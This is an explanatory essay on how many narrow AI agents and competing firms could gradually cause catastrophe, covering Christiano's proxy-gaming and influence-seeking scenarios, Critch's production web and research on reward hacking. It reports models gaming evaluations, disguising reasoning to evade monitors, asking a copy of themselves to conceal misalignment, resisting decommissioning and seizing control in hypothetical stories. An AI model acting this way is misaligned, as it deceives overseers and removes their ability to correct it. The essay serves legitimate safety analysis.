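# How people and many narrow AI agents could cause a catastrophe together during a gradual AI transition

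## What kind of failure is this, and how does it differ from one system taking over?

Most accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe centre on a single system. Developers build a machine far more capable than themselves, its goals differ from the ones they intended, and it takes control before anyone can stop it. A smaller body of work describes a catastrophe that no single system causes. AI spreads through companies, governments and households over years, and each system does a limited job, usually well enough that its owners keep it. The harm comes from how these systems, and the people and organisations using them, affect one another.

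Road traffic illustrates the difference. A road can close because one lorry overturns across both lanes, or it can jam without any accident on the first day of the school holidays because thousands of drivers set off at the time that suited each of them. In the second case, every car works, every driver may be careful, and the jam would have been just as long if any one of them had stayed at home. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) tells several stories of human extinction that happen in this second way, in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause".

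### The basic terms

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. It picks a step, uses a tool, checks the result and continues. A *narrow agent* does this within a limited role and with limited permissions. For example, a program that handles a shop's refund requests and can pay out up to fifty pounds without approval is a narrow agent.

The word "narrow" used to describe what a system was able to do. A translation program, for example, could only translate. Today the refund agent is more likely to be a general-purpose language model to which the shop has given instructions, a few tools and a spending limit. The same model, given other instructions, writes software or screens job applicants. The agent is narrow because of the limits on its use. This changes how to read older scenarios, which often assumed limited ability. An employee can now widen an agent's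 role in an afternoon by granting a permission, with no new research. Agents in firms that have never dealt with each other may also run on the same model and share its mistakes.

A model's test scores are therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do in a given role. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the steps by which AI could lead to disaster and the barriers that would have to fail along the way, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally that a modest ability can have large effects if it works through a powerful interface or feeds a critical decision, while an excellent one may have no effect beyond the place where people use it. They also distinguish the freedom an operator grants a system from how reliably the system uses it, and it is ordinary for an unreliable agent to have broad permissions.

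A *gradual transition* is one in which AI takes over tasks and decisions over years, with no sudden jump to one dominant system. A *multipolar* situation has several powerful actors, and a *unipolar* one has a single powerful actor. Critch treats speed and the number of actors as separate axes of a grid and describes both slow and fast multipolar scenarios, so a world with many actors could still change quickly. The failures discussed here are both gradual and multipolar.

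*Single-agent alignment* is the degree to which one AI system does what its user or owner wants. A refund agent that does exactly what the shop wants has high single-agent alignment, even if customers dislike it or the results are bad when every shop in the country installs one.

The last distinction concerns the size of the loss. A *catastrophic* harm is one on the scale of a civilisation. An *existential* harm is one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects or drastically cuts them down. Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential: the death of every human being, a collapse after which people can never rebuild a viable civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over where civilisation goes. A catastrophe that kills millions may still leave the survivors able to recover. In the other direction, people could lose their influence for good while remaining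 numerous and well fed, with no catastrophe along the way. The two authors keep both routes in view by splitting the total probability:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

$E$ stands for any of the three permanent outcomes, $C$ for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI played a part, and $C^c$ for no such catastrophe. $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and the paper gives no numbers for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after it is 90 per cent. The first term is then 1 per cent. If the final term, the chance of a quiet and permanent loss of influence, is 2 per cent, the total risk is 3 per cent, and an analyst who studies only disasters misses two thirds of it.

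Handing work to machines, even on an enormous scale, does not permanently disempower people as long as they can contest decisions, change the systems' objectives and replace the systems. Anyone who claims that the quiet route leads to a permanent loss of control has to explain why people would lose all of those options. A long period without recovery is not enough to show that the loss is permanent.

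### Accident, misuse and structure

Until the late 2010s, policy discussion tended to sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this left out a large class of harms, which they called structural.

In a misuse case, a person uses AI unethically, for example by making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic recording) to disrupt politics. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. A *structural risk* comes from the incentives and relations between actors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War. On this reading, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that states had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed governments with largely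 defensive aims towards war. The trains ran as their engineers intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

They distinguish the cases by asking how much the risk would change if one agent behaved differently. The chance of harm drops considerably if the forger loses interest or the engineer takes more care, but it stays roughly the same in a structural case. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

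AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no AI weapon is used. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Better collection and processing of data might let one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles closely enough to destroy them first. The threatened state would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe present this as a possibility that deserves study, without saying how likely it is.

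Existing pressures also influence the design of AI systems. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its rivals. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

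The Uber case also shows how loosely the labels accident, misuse and structure fit. If the engineers had left the brake on, the victim would probably have lived, so by the one-agent test this death was avoidable. But they and others like them would still have faced the pressure that led them to switch it off. It seems better to ask whether accident, misuse and structure each played a part in an event than to assign the event to only one of them. Otherwise almost any harm could be classed as structural, since almost any harm has an incentive somewhere in its history. Critch's separate reservation is that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the feedback that keeps a harmful structure in place once it exists.

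### A transition without a dominant agent

Structural risk is a category of cause, so it does not explain what a world full of limited AI systems would look like, or why one might arise when a single all-purpose machine seems the more obvious end point. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the clearest early answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that advanced AI would arrive as an expanding range of services, each performing a task, such as translating a text or designing a part, within limits on time and resources. One of these services would be the development of new services. With enough of them, the whole range could do anything that an artificial general intelligence (a single system with human-level or better ability across the board) could do, although no one service would have all the abilities or a plan for the world.

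The same reasoning applies to runaway AI progress. Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing algorithms, building tests and searching for better architectures. As AI automates these jobs one at a time, progress speeds up across the research process. This doesn't require the single machine of the classic story, which repeatedly rewrites itself to become smarter. In his account, agents are an optional product of automated research.

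Drexler thought this made AI safer in several ways. Firms would have little reason to build a risky self-modifying agent if they could buy the same results as services. A system built for a bounded task also gains nothing by gathering resources or resisting shutdown, whereas a system with open-ended aims might do both because they help with almost any long-term goal. A collection of services is also not a single agent, so someone who distrusts one system's advice can ask its competitor, and developers can use one system to criticise another's proposals. Drexler thought collusion between such systems would be fragile, because a fixed function, which only turns an input into an output, cannot negotiate or adjust its behaviour to another system's purposes.

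Drexler's picture of an economy full of AI services still holds, but the built-in limits he counted on are weaker than he expected. He wrote his report between late 2016 and late 2018, and he expected broad competence to come from combining specialised components. He did allow for broad knowledge inside a narrow service. For example, a translation system might know a great deal of physics and history, but optimisation for quality and efficiency would direct all of its computation to translating. Giving a general model a job description does not limit it in this way. The model keeps its other abilities, and an agent that remembers past exchanges and can send messages is no longer a fixed function in Drexler's sense.

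Drexler acknowledged several unsolved problems. AI services could strengthen people with bad intentions. They could disrupt employment, privacy and military security without anyone meaning harm, and they could please the people they damage, as addictive games already do. Linked services might also begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and Drexler called for more study of how to avoid this. He also observed that organisations using AI services would seek resources and power. Other writers feared that a machine would do this, but firms and states already do, and AI services would give them much better tools for it.

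Later writers differ most from Drexler on whether people would keep the important decisions. He accepted that competition would lead people to hand fast, tactical choices to machines, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He thought strategy was different because quality matters more than speed there. A system that could make an excellent decision could also offer a list of excellent options, and a person could choose from the list, on instinct if time was short. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

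This is a good argument about one leader facing one large decision. It is weaker when control is lost through thousands of small delegations, none of which looks strategic to the person making it. It also assumes that choosing from the list amounts to control. Sienicki and Sienicki set a higher standard, under which a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to step in and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. A minister who picks one of three options she cannot evaluate has kept her authority in Drexler's sense, but she may have little by Sienicki and Sienicki's standard.

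### The whole arrangement as the unit of study

Testing components one at a time will miss any harm that arises while every component works. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore analyze AI systems, humans, institutions, infrastructure and incentives as a single system. People set objectives and permissions, models produce recommendations or actions, institutions decide which of these take effect, infrastructure carries them out, and incentives affect which safeguards people install.

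If a bank lets an agent approve small loans, testing the agent alone shows whether it follows the bank's lending policy. Examining the whole arrangement also means asking who can overturn a refusal and whether that person has time to read the file, whether rival banks use the same model and would all stop lending in the same week, and whether the bank could still assess loans if it switched the agent off. A model developer can't answer these questions in the laboratory, and the answers can change even if the model doesn't.

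When many agents and organisations are involved, two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. In a *correlated failure*, many agents go wrong at the same time because they share a model, data or a weakness. In a *cascade*, a failure in one part causes further failures in the parts connected to it. Using a variety of models helps against correlated failure, while a cascade calls for fallback arrangements that do not depend on the part that failed. In either case, switching off the system where the problem began may do little if other organisations have already acted on its output.

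What the two authors provide is a list of parts. They say so themselves: the list leaves out how the parts affect one another, and anyone who assesses a real case must supply the connections. Their equations for the various routes to disaster are likewise uncalibrated sketches. A list this broad rules nothing out, and almost any event involves people, institutions and incentives. Its value depends on whether somebody can name the specific connection that turns tolerable local behaviour into an intolerable result. The main scenarios in the literature each propose one:

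- **Paul Christiano:** AI grows better at pursuing proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about, and people lose the ability to steer towards anything else.
- **Andrew Critch:** competition pushes firms to automate until they form a "production web" that trades within itself and no longer needs human decisions.
- **Jan Kulveit and colleagues:** gradual disempowerment, a slow and lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.
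- **Atoosa Kasirzadeh:** accumulative risk, in which many moderate harms wear down a society's capacity to recover until it collapses.
- **Lewis Hammond and colleagues:** groups of agents that fail through poor coordination, conflict or collusion, even where each agent serves its own user.

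## How could AI that pursues measurable goals leave people without control?

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages on voters like him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is a different job, because no result comes back at the end of the week, and perhaps none ever does. Whoever helps him has to understand the question. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, used this example to argue that machine learning mostly improves work like the campaign's. It lets firms and governments search through enormous numbers of strategies, but only for goals they can score quickly. Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave several more pairs:

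| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

Institutions already tend to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as sales targets. Christiano worries that AI will make them far better at achieving these goals and only slightly better at achieving goals that are hard to measure. People still steer society to some extent by talking and arguing about the future they want. On his account, their influence shrinks as human reasoning competes with methods refined by trial and error, until the pursuit of easily measured goals determines society's direction.

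### Reported crime, year by year

In Christiano's law enforcement example, the police at first drive down complaints and people feel safer, but in the end the safety is an illusion. The steps and numbers below are hypothetical and show how a city might get from one to the other.

Suppose the city hands AI systems a growing share of police work, including patrol routes, call handling and replies to complaints, and judges them by the number of crimes reported each month:

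$$R = r \times C$$

The council sees the number of crimes that victims report. A 10 per cent fall in the share of crimes reported lowers that number as much as a 10 per cent fall in the number of crimes committed.

| Year | Crimes committed per month ($C$) | Share reported ($r$) | Reported crimes ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| 2 | 850 | 60% | 510 |
| 4 | 800 | 50% | 400 |
| 6 | 900 | 35% | 315 |
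| 8 | 1,100 | 20% | 220 |

In the first two years, the easiest way to improve the council's figure is to prevent burglaries by sending patrols where burglars are active. By year four the easy prevention is done. Meanwhile, the call-handling software has tried thousands of wordings and, without anyone asking for it, kept one that leaves fewer callers willing to file a report. Patrols follow the reports, so districts where people have stopped reporting lose their officers, and by year six burglary there is rising. In year eight the city has more crime than at the start, while the council's figure has improved by 63 per cent.

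This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure that used to track a goal stops tracking it once people make the measure their target. In year 0, reported crime was a fair guide to crime because nobody was trying to change $r$. After that, the proxy improves in every row, but the real goal improves until year four and then gets worse.

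Something similar happens when developers train language models. They often train the main model to score well with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the true reward fell predictably as training moved the main model further from its starting point.

A council that compared its figures with hospital admissions would spot the problem, and Christiano expects that for a while people will recognise bad proxies, replace them and ban the worst methods. But if the council adds a yearly survey of how safe residents feel, the systems are rewarded for learning what reassures people in the week before the survey. As the tricks multiply, finding them becomes too complicated for the council's staff, so the council gives that job to another AI system, which needs a score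 of its own. The outcome Christiano describes for law enforcement includes hidden failures, suppressed complaints, and the manipulation and coercion of citizens. In his scenario, companies also profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and advisers persuade investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't.

There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while and educated observers disagree in good faith about whether the situation is bad. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Christiano calls this outcome "going out with a whimper".

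### Systems that seek influence

The police systems in this example pursue only their target figure. The other half of *What failure looks like* covers systems that have other goals but behave well for the time being. Training tries out vast numbers of policies (ways for a system to choose its actions) and keeps the ones that score well. If one of these policies understands the world and seeks influence, it will score well because that helps it gain influence, and training will give no advantage to a system that simply does the job.

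Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. It could be common, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the developers intended is very specific. But training modifies successful policies step by step, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. This does not fully reassure him, because a sophisticated system with an imperfect grasp of its goal could improve its score either by understanding the goal better or by seeking influence a little more, and training would reinforce either change.

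Once influence-seeking systems exist, they are hard to remove. If developers favour systems that seem helpful and straightforward, they train influence-seeking systems to seem that way too. Inspectors have to understand more than the system they inspect. When people no longer do, AI systems must do the inspecting, and the same training pressure acts on them.

There may be no dramatic failure for years. Influence-seeking systems provide useful services and sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company runs off with the money or a law-enforcement system resists being decommissioned. If people deal well with the small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify an expensive response. Meanwhile, society grows more dependent on automated systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. From then on, an influence-seeking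 system would gain more from a collapse than from continuing to behave well.

Christiano expects people to lose control during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few AI systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. This puts other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and they fail too, while frightened people make mistakes. The failures cascade, and they are also correlated because many systems face the same change of incentives at once. He calls this "going out with a bang", but he says it could also be bloodless, with military leaders giving an order that nothing obeys.

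Older accounts of AI takeover described a single system that behaved well until it was strong enough to stop behaving well. In this scenario, many systems across society make the same change piecemeal. This half of the argument depends on more assumptions than the police example, which needs only a bad proxy and software that is good at improving the score on it. Here, the systems must have goals that nobody intended and enough understanding to hide them, and many of them, including some competitors, must stop cooperating in the same crisis.

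Christiano nevertheless classes both as failures of *intent alignment*, which is the property that AI systems try to do what their operators want. Software that discourages victims from reporting burglaries is not trying to do what the city wants, even though it does what the city rewards. He also sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing the proxy.

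### Every repair needs a score

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) takes up an obvious reply to the 2019 post, that a competent society would keep fixing its measures. *Outer alignment* is about whether the training objective captures what people want, and *inner alignment* is about whether the trained system actually pursues that objective. The story assumes the inner problem is small, so its machines really do try to make things look good by the standards of a well-informed human judge. Christiano describes it as a story in which society handles AI better than he expects and the outcome is still worse than he expects.

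People begin by delegating factories, warehouses, shipping and construction to AI systems, which also write code, invest money, audit companies, design drones, advise the US military on what to buy, and build new AI systems. At first the people in charge understand what the systems are doing. Later they can no longer judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they judge by results, such as whether the account balance goes up and whether cities survive the war games. Three early problems show what this approach misses. The last column of the table lists what each repair rewards.

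| What went wrong | Repair | What the system now has to secure |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser put a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money | A large penalty if the client eventually discovers fraud | Gains that nobody later recognises as fraud |
| A factory colluded with its auditors to inflate a quarterly report | Use the corrected figures and add a penalty | Accounts that no later audit corrects |
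| Drones in a war game let a city fall and corrupted the messages coming out of it | Check satellites and other indicators too | A city that looks safe on every indicator |

Each repair is an improvement. Fraud that nobody discovers is rarer and harder to commit than ordinary fraud, and for a long time the easiest way to avoid getting caught is to be honest. Society then audits the auditors, puts cameras in their offices and trains AI systems to predict what thousands of sensors will show, so that anything odd stands out. When criminals start using drones that nobody can trace, new regulations make each attack traceable to someone, and the drones become safe. Nobody quite understands how the regulations work, but people can see that they do because no one is dying.

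In the story, the measurement system grows until it is as hard to understand as the things it measures. Watchdogs still raise alarms, but people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem, even though exposing a plot might earn them a reward. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms a person could follow. People who take a factory apart find machinery whose purpose they can't identify. At an earlier stage, people could still shut everything down, but no country will do so alone because it would become militarily irrelevant.

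People avoid any catastrophe that cameras would record, because forecasts reveal it first. The failure that eventually happens is one that no report shows. Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, and permanently replace the training records with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The outcome is perfect by the machines' standard, even though people are dead or powerless.

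Competition between firms drives the disaster in the production web, a scenario from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In Christiano's story, the main weakness is that people can only reward what they can check, and competition matters mainly because it stops them from slowing down.

He acknowledges that the story has weak points. He doubts that a real society would be as competent and united as the one he describes, and thinks fraud and theft by AI would likely destroy its ability to correct problems much earlier. He also says little about how AI assistants might help with alignment research. The timing matters most. The story allows about three years between a slightly strange world and one changing beyond recognition, though he guesses it could take anywhere from three to thirty. He finds a slower version much less frightening because people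 would have time to solve the problems.

### What researchers thought in 2020

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) went out in August 2020, between the two posts, to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, each of the two halves of *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

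The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely. Every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, while 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three of them. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median combined estimate for the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control was 50 per cent, and 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence scenario since entering the field.

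These numbers reflect opinion in one small community more than two years before ChatGPT's release. They don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, since every question assumed one. The organisers advised caution because the design had flaws, including unclear wording about whether to count disasters that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. The survey does show that, even in 2020, researchers in this field did not treat a sudden takeover by one system as the obvious default.

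### Gaming in current models

Researchers can now test one claim in Christiano's argument, that AI systems will choose the score over the goal when the two conflict. They call this behavior *reward hacking*. By mid-2025 it was common enough that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published a post about it, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models from several developers had exploited bugs in scoring code or tampered with a task's set-up. The models weren't misreading what users wanted, since they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

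Telling a model not to cheat does not always work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task on which a model cheated in 80 per cent of runs. The rate was still 80 per cent when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and it was 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. One task is too little evidence to show that the second request increased cheating. Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous, but his overview also reports results that point the other way.

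Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the finding closest to Christiano's contrast in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*. They gave 17 language models 38 research tasks without suggesting that the models should cheat. The models gamed the evaluation in 30.5 per cent of attempts at open-ended research projects and 2.9 per cent of attempts at tightly specified tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups of tasks differ in more than how well a score captures the aim.

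Difficulty also affects whether models cheat. In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nearly every coding model tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems, even though Gui had removed the answers from the test environment. Gui chose the tasks because they were hard, so the results do not show how often models cheat in ordinary work.

Rates of reward hacking also differ widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A related DeepSeek model that had not gone through the same reinforcement learning (training by reward) scored 0.6 per cent, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review that warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. One benchmark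 found less cheating among stronger models, and two others found more, each with one family of models as an exception. Christiano's account does not depend on the rate rising with ability, but it does require the problem to persist as systems improve, and the zero rates show that developers can at least suppress it on familiar tests. Thaman also found that some models that behave on standard tasks start gaming the harder versions.

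Most of this happens in tests, but Rogero also cites an analysis of real coding sessions by Transluce, a research organisation. Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both and classed nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts as severe. That rate is modest, though coding agents now handle a great many sessions.

Rogero reports that Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the behaviour from casual conversation but not from complex tasks. Training on a bad proxy, the concern of the first half of Christiano's 2019 post, may therefore help produce the influence-seeking systems described in the second half. The researchers also found that telling the model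 during training that the hacking was allowed partly remedied the problem, but nobody understands well why this works.

### Would people notice, and could measurement keep up?

So far, people have noticed AI systems gaming their measures in many published cases. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they counted as success. METR considers none of these numbers robust. The cheating made a leading measure of AI progress unreliable for Sol, but METR detected the problem and reported it.

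METR found the openness of the misconduct somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that the same monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. But METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. Christiano's watchdogs face the same problem on a larger scale.

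A fix for cheating can give AI models something new to game. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can scan it for signs of cheating. Rogero reports from OpenAI's research that when developers build this scan into the training reward, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating. This is a reason to keep some checks out of training altogether, and METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's reasoning. Huang and colleagues also call for measures that the agent cannot control.

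Larger models do not automatically make better judges, and improving them takes work aimed specifically at judging. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests in which eight openly available reward models chose between a good answer and one written to exploit their weaknesses. The models' average accuracy ranged from 68 to 84 per cent, and several did worse than a coin toss on particular tricks. The model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network) did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

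An occasional check that the system cannot influence is a stronger defence than better scores. In the police example, the council could send interviewers with no link to the police to ask a thousand randomly chosen households about burglaries. This would be slow and expensive, but it would expose the fraud by year four. Rare checks like this can keep an easily measured proxy reliable as long as someone who takes enough trouble can still find out the truth. Christiano's factory full of unidentifiable machinery is frightening because nobody can do so there. People can still find out the truth about most of what AI agents do today, although Rogero cites work suggesting that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents outgrow the systems that check them.

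Noticing a problem is also only useful if people can still act on it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared delegating work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than the humans who hired them. By then the humans have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them from undoing the change. He said that almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would not want it undone. If that is right, independent checks have to come while people can still do without the systems they are checking.

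## How could competition push people out of decisions that matter?

An independent check takes time and money, and a firm that pays for one may lose business to rivals that don't. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates where this pressure could lead with the story of the production web, a network of automated companies. Critch tells several versions of the story, in which different jobs and institutions change first but the outcome is the same.

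### The production web

In the story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and several technology companies build it into management software. The software analyzes a company's cash flow, workflows, messages and working relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their teams almost without them and can even handle conflicts between colleagues. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and some replace their chief executives with it. Those that automate least begin to fall behind.

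Automated companies respond faster and can handle more deals at once. Over time, those in materials, property, construction and utilities form their own small economy with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything from the right materials. One company in the network develops a version of the software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the staff at most of these companies, and the staff receive generous retirement packages. The network can then run without input from outside companies.

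Goods and services become very cheap, so customers have little to complain about. But the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and without ordinary payment records auditors learn very little. The courts offer no remedy either, because antitrust law depends on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers seem to be doing well. Each company roughly tries to maximise production in its industry, but its behaviour really depends on an opaque network of parameters that developers tuned during the early boom. Even its board can't tell whether it is serving people or merely keeping them happy.

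By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please people to keep producing. They gradually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

The ending of this scenario is the easiest part to doubt, and critics say that firms which destroy their own shareholders' water supply are simply misaligned. But the earlier steps can happen without hidden goals, because a company that buys better software, trades with the quickest partner and pays its staff to retire early is doing what its owners want.

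### Changing the order of events

Critch labels the story above version 1a. Versions 1b and 1c change who does what:

| | 1a | 1b | 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated first | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| Jobs automated later | Engineering | Management | Engineering |
| Money | Companies leave the banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep the companies as customers |
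| Governments | Lose track of the companies | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, then relax their rules |
| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

Governments lack information in 1a, but in 1c they demand that the companies and their banks report what they spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose significance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Better reporting doesn't help if governments can't act on it without losing significance or fighting a civil war.

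In a fourth version, the story takes little more than a year. The number of automated organisations earning a new digital currency by brokering deals grows from five to dozens in a month, and within five months they have arrangements with almost every major company. They keep the public on their side with free houses and favourable news.

Similar ideas had already appeared. In 2016 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually disregards human values. Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) treated mass unemployment from automation as a possible slippery slope towards extinction.

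### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the person at the front may change several times, and whoever is there chooses the route.

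Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI. Aligning or shutting down one company's system may not stop a harmful process, and could even be harder than changing the conditions all the companies face.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains it in terms of roles. To understand why a market fails, it may be more useful to ask whether it has monopolies, unions and captured regulators than to ask what a particular firm will do. Gilbert expects that the most likely failures will be market failures, which may call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Not all of these processes are harmful. For example, Critch supports a proposal to have suppliers of AI regulation compete in something like a market, and hopes this would help regulation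 keep pace with the technology.

If machines persistently replace people, a control loop is probably behind it. A thermostat is a simple example. It turns the heating on when a room cools and off when the room is warm, so the temperature returns to its setting whatever cooled the room. Critch argues that competition to produce works similarly. A company that keeps people in slow parts of its work loses orders to faster rivals. It then either automates those parts or shrinks as rivals take over its customers. In both cases, people do less of the work. We can therefore predict that machines will replace people without knowing whether managers or engineers will go first.

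The three versions don't show that the real economy works this way, since one author wrote all three endings. The loop also depends on customers rewarding speed and low prices more than human judgement, which varies between industries. If passengers refuse to board planes without pilots, airlines have to keep pilots to compete. Critch accepts that competition works differently across industries and cites policy research which found that races towards higher safety standards also have precedents. The argument is strongest where buyers can't see whether a person was involved, as in trade between two automated firms.

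An agent-focused explanation of a production web disaster says that many agents each played a significant part, so the natural remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against sidelining or killing people. An agent-agnostic explanation says that pressure to produce gradually excluded people, so the natural remedy is to reduce that pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch considers the two explanations compatible and thinks both remedies are arguably necessary. He says nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

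### Two firms and a human check

A small game shows how careful owners with obedient agents could still end up removing people from decisions. Two rival freight firms each use an AI agent to negotiate contracts. Each firm can keep or drop a *check-in*, a rule that a person must review every contract before the agent signs it. Check-ins prevent some bad contracts but slow the firm down. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of pounds, with firm A's first.

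| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops check-ins** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A's owner asks the agent which choice would earn more. If B keeps its check-ins, A earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops them, A earns 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. Dropping them earns more in both cases, so an honest and obedient agent recommends it. B's agent reasons the same way. Both firms drop their check-ins and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each by keeping them. Replacing either agent with a more faithful one would change nothing. This is a *collective action problem*, in which each actor's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together.

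Now suppose a regulator fines any firm that drops its check-ins, and call the fine $p$. Dropping now earns $4 - p$ if the rival keeps its check-ins and $2 - p$ if it doesn't. Keeping them is better in both cases if

$$4 - p < 3 \quad \text{and} \quad 2 - p < 1,$$

and both conditions reduce to $p > 1$. With a fine of 1.5, for example, dropping earns 2.5 or 0.5, while keeping earns 3 or 1. Both firms keep their check-ins, each earns 3, and nobody pays the fine. The same agents, with the same loyalty to their owners, now give the opposite advice.

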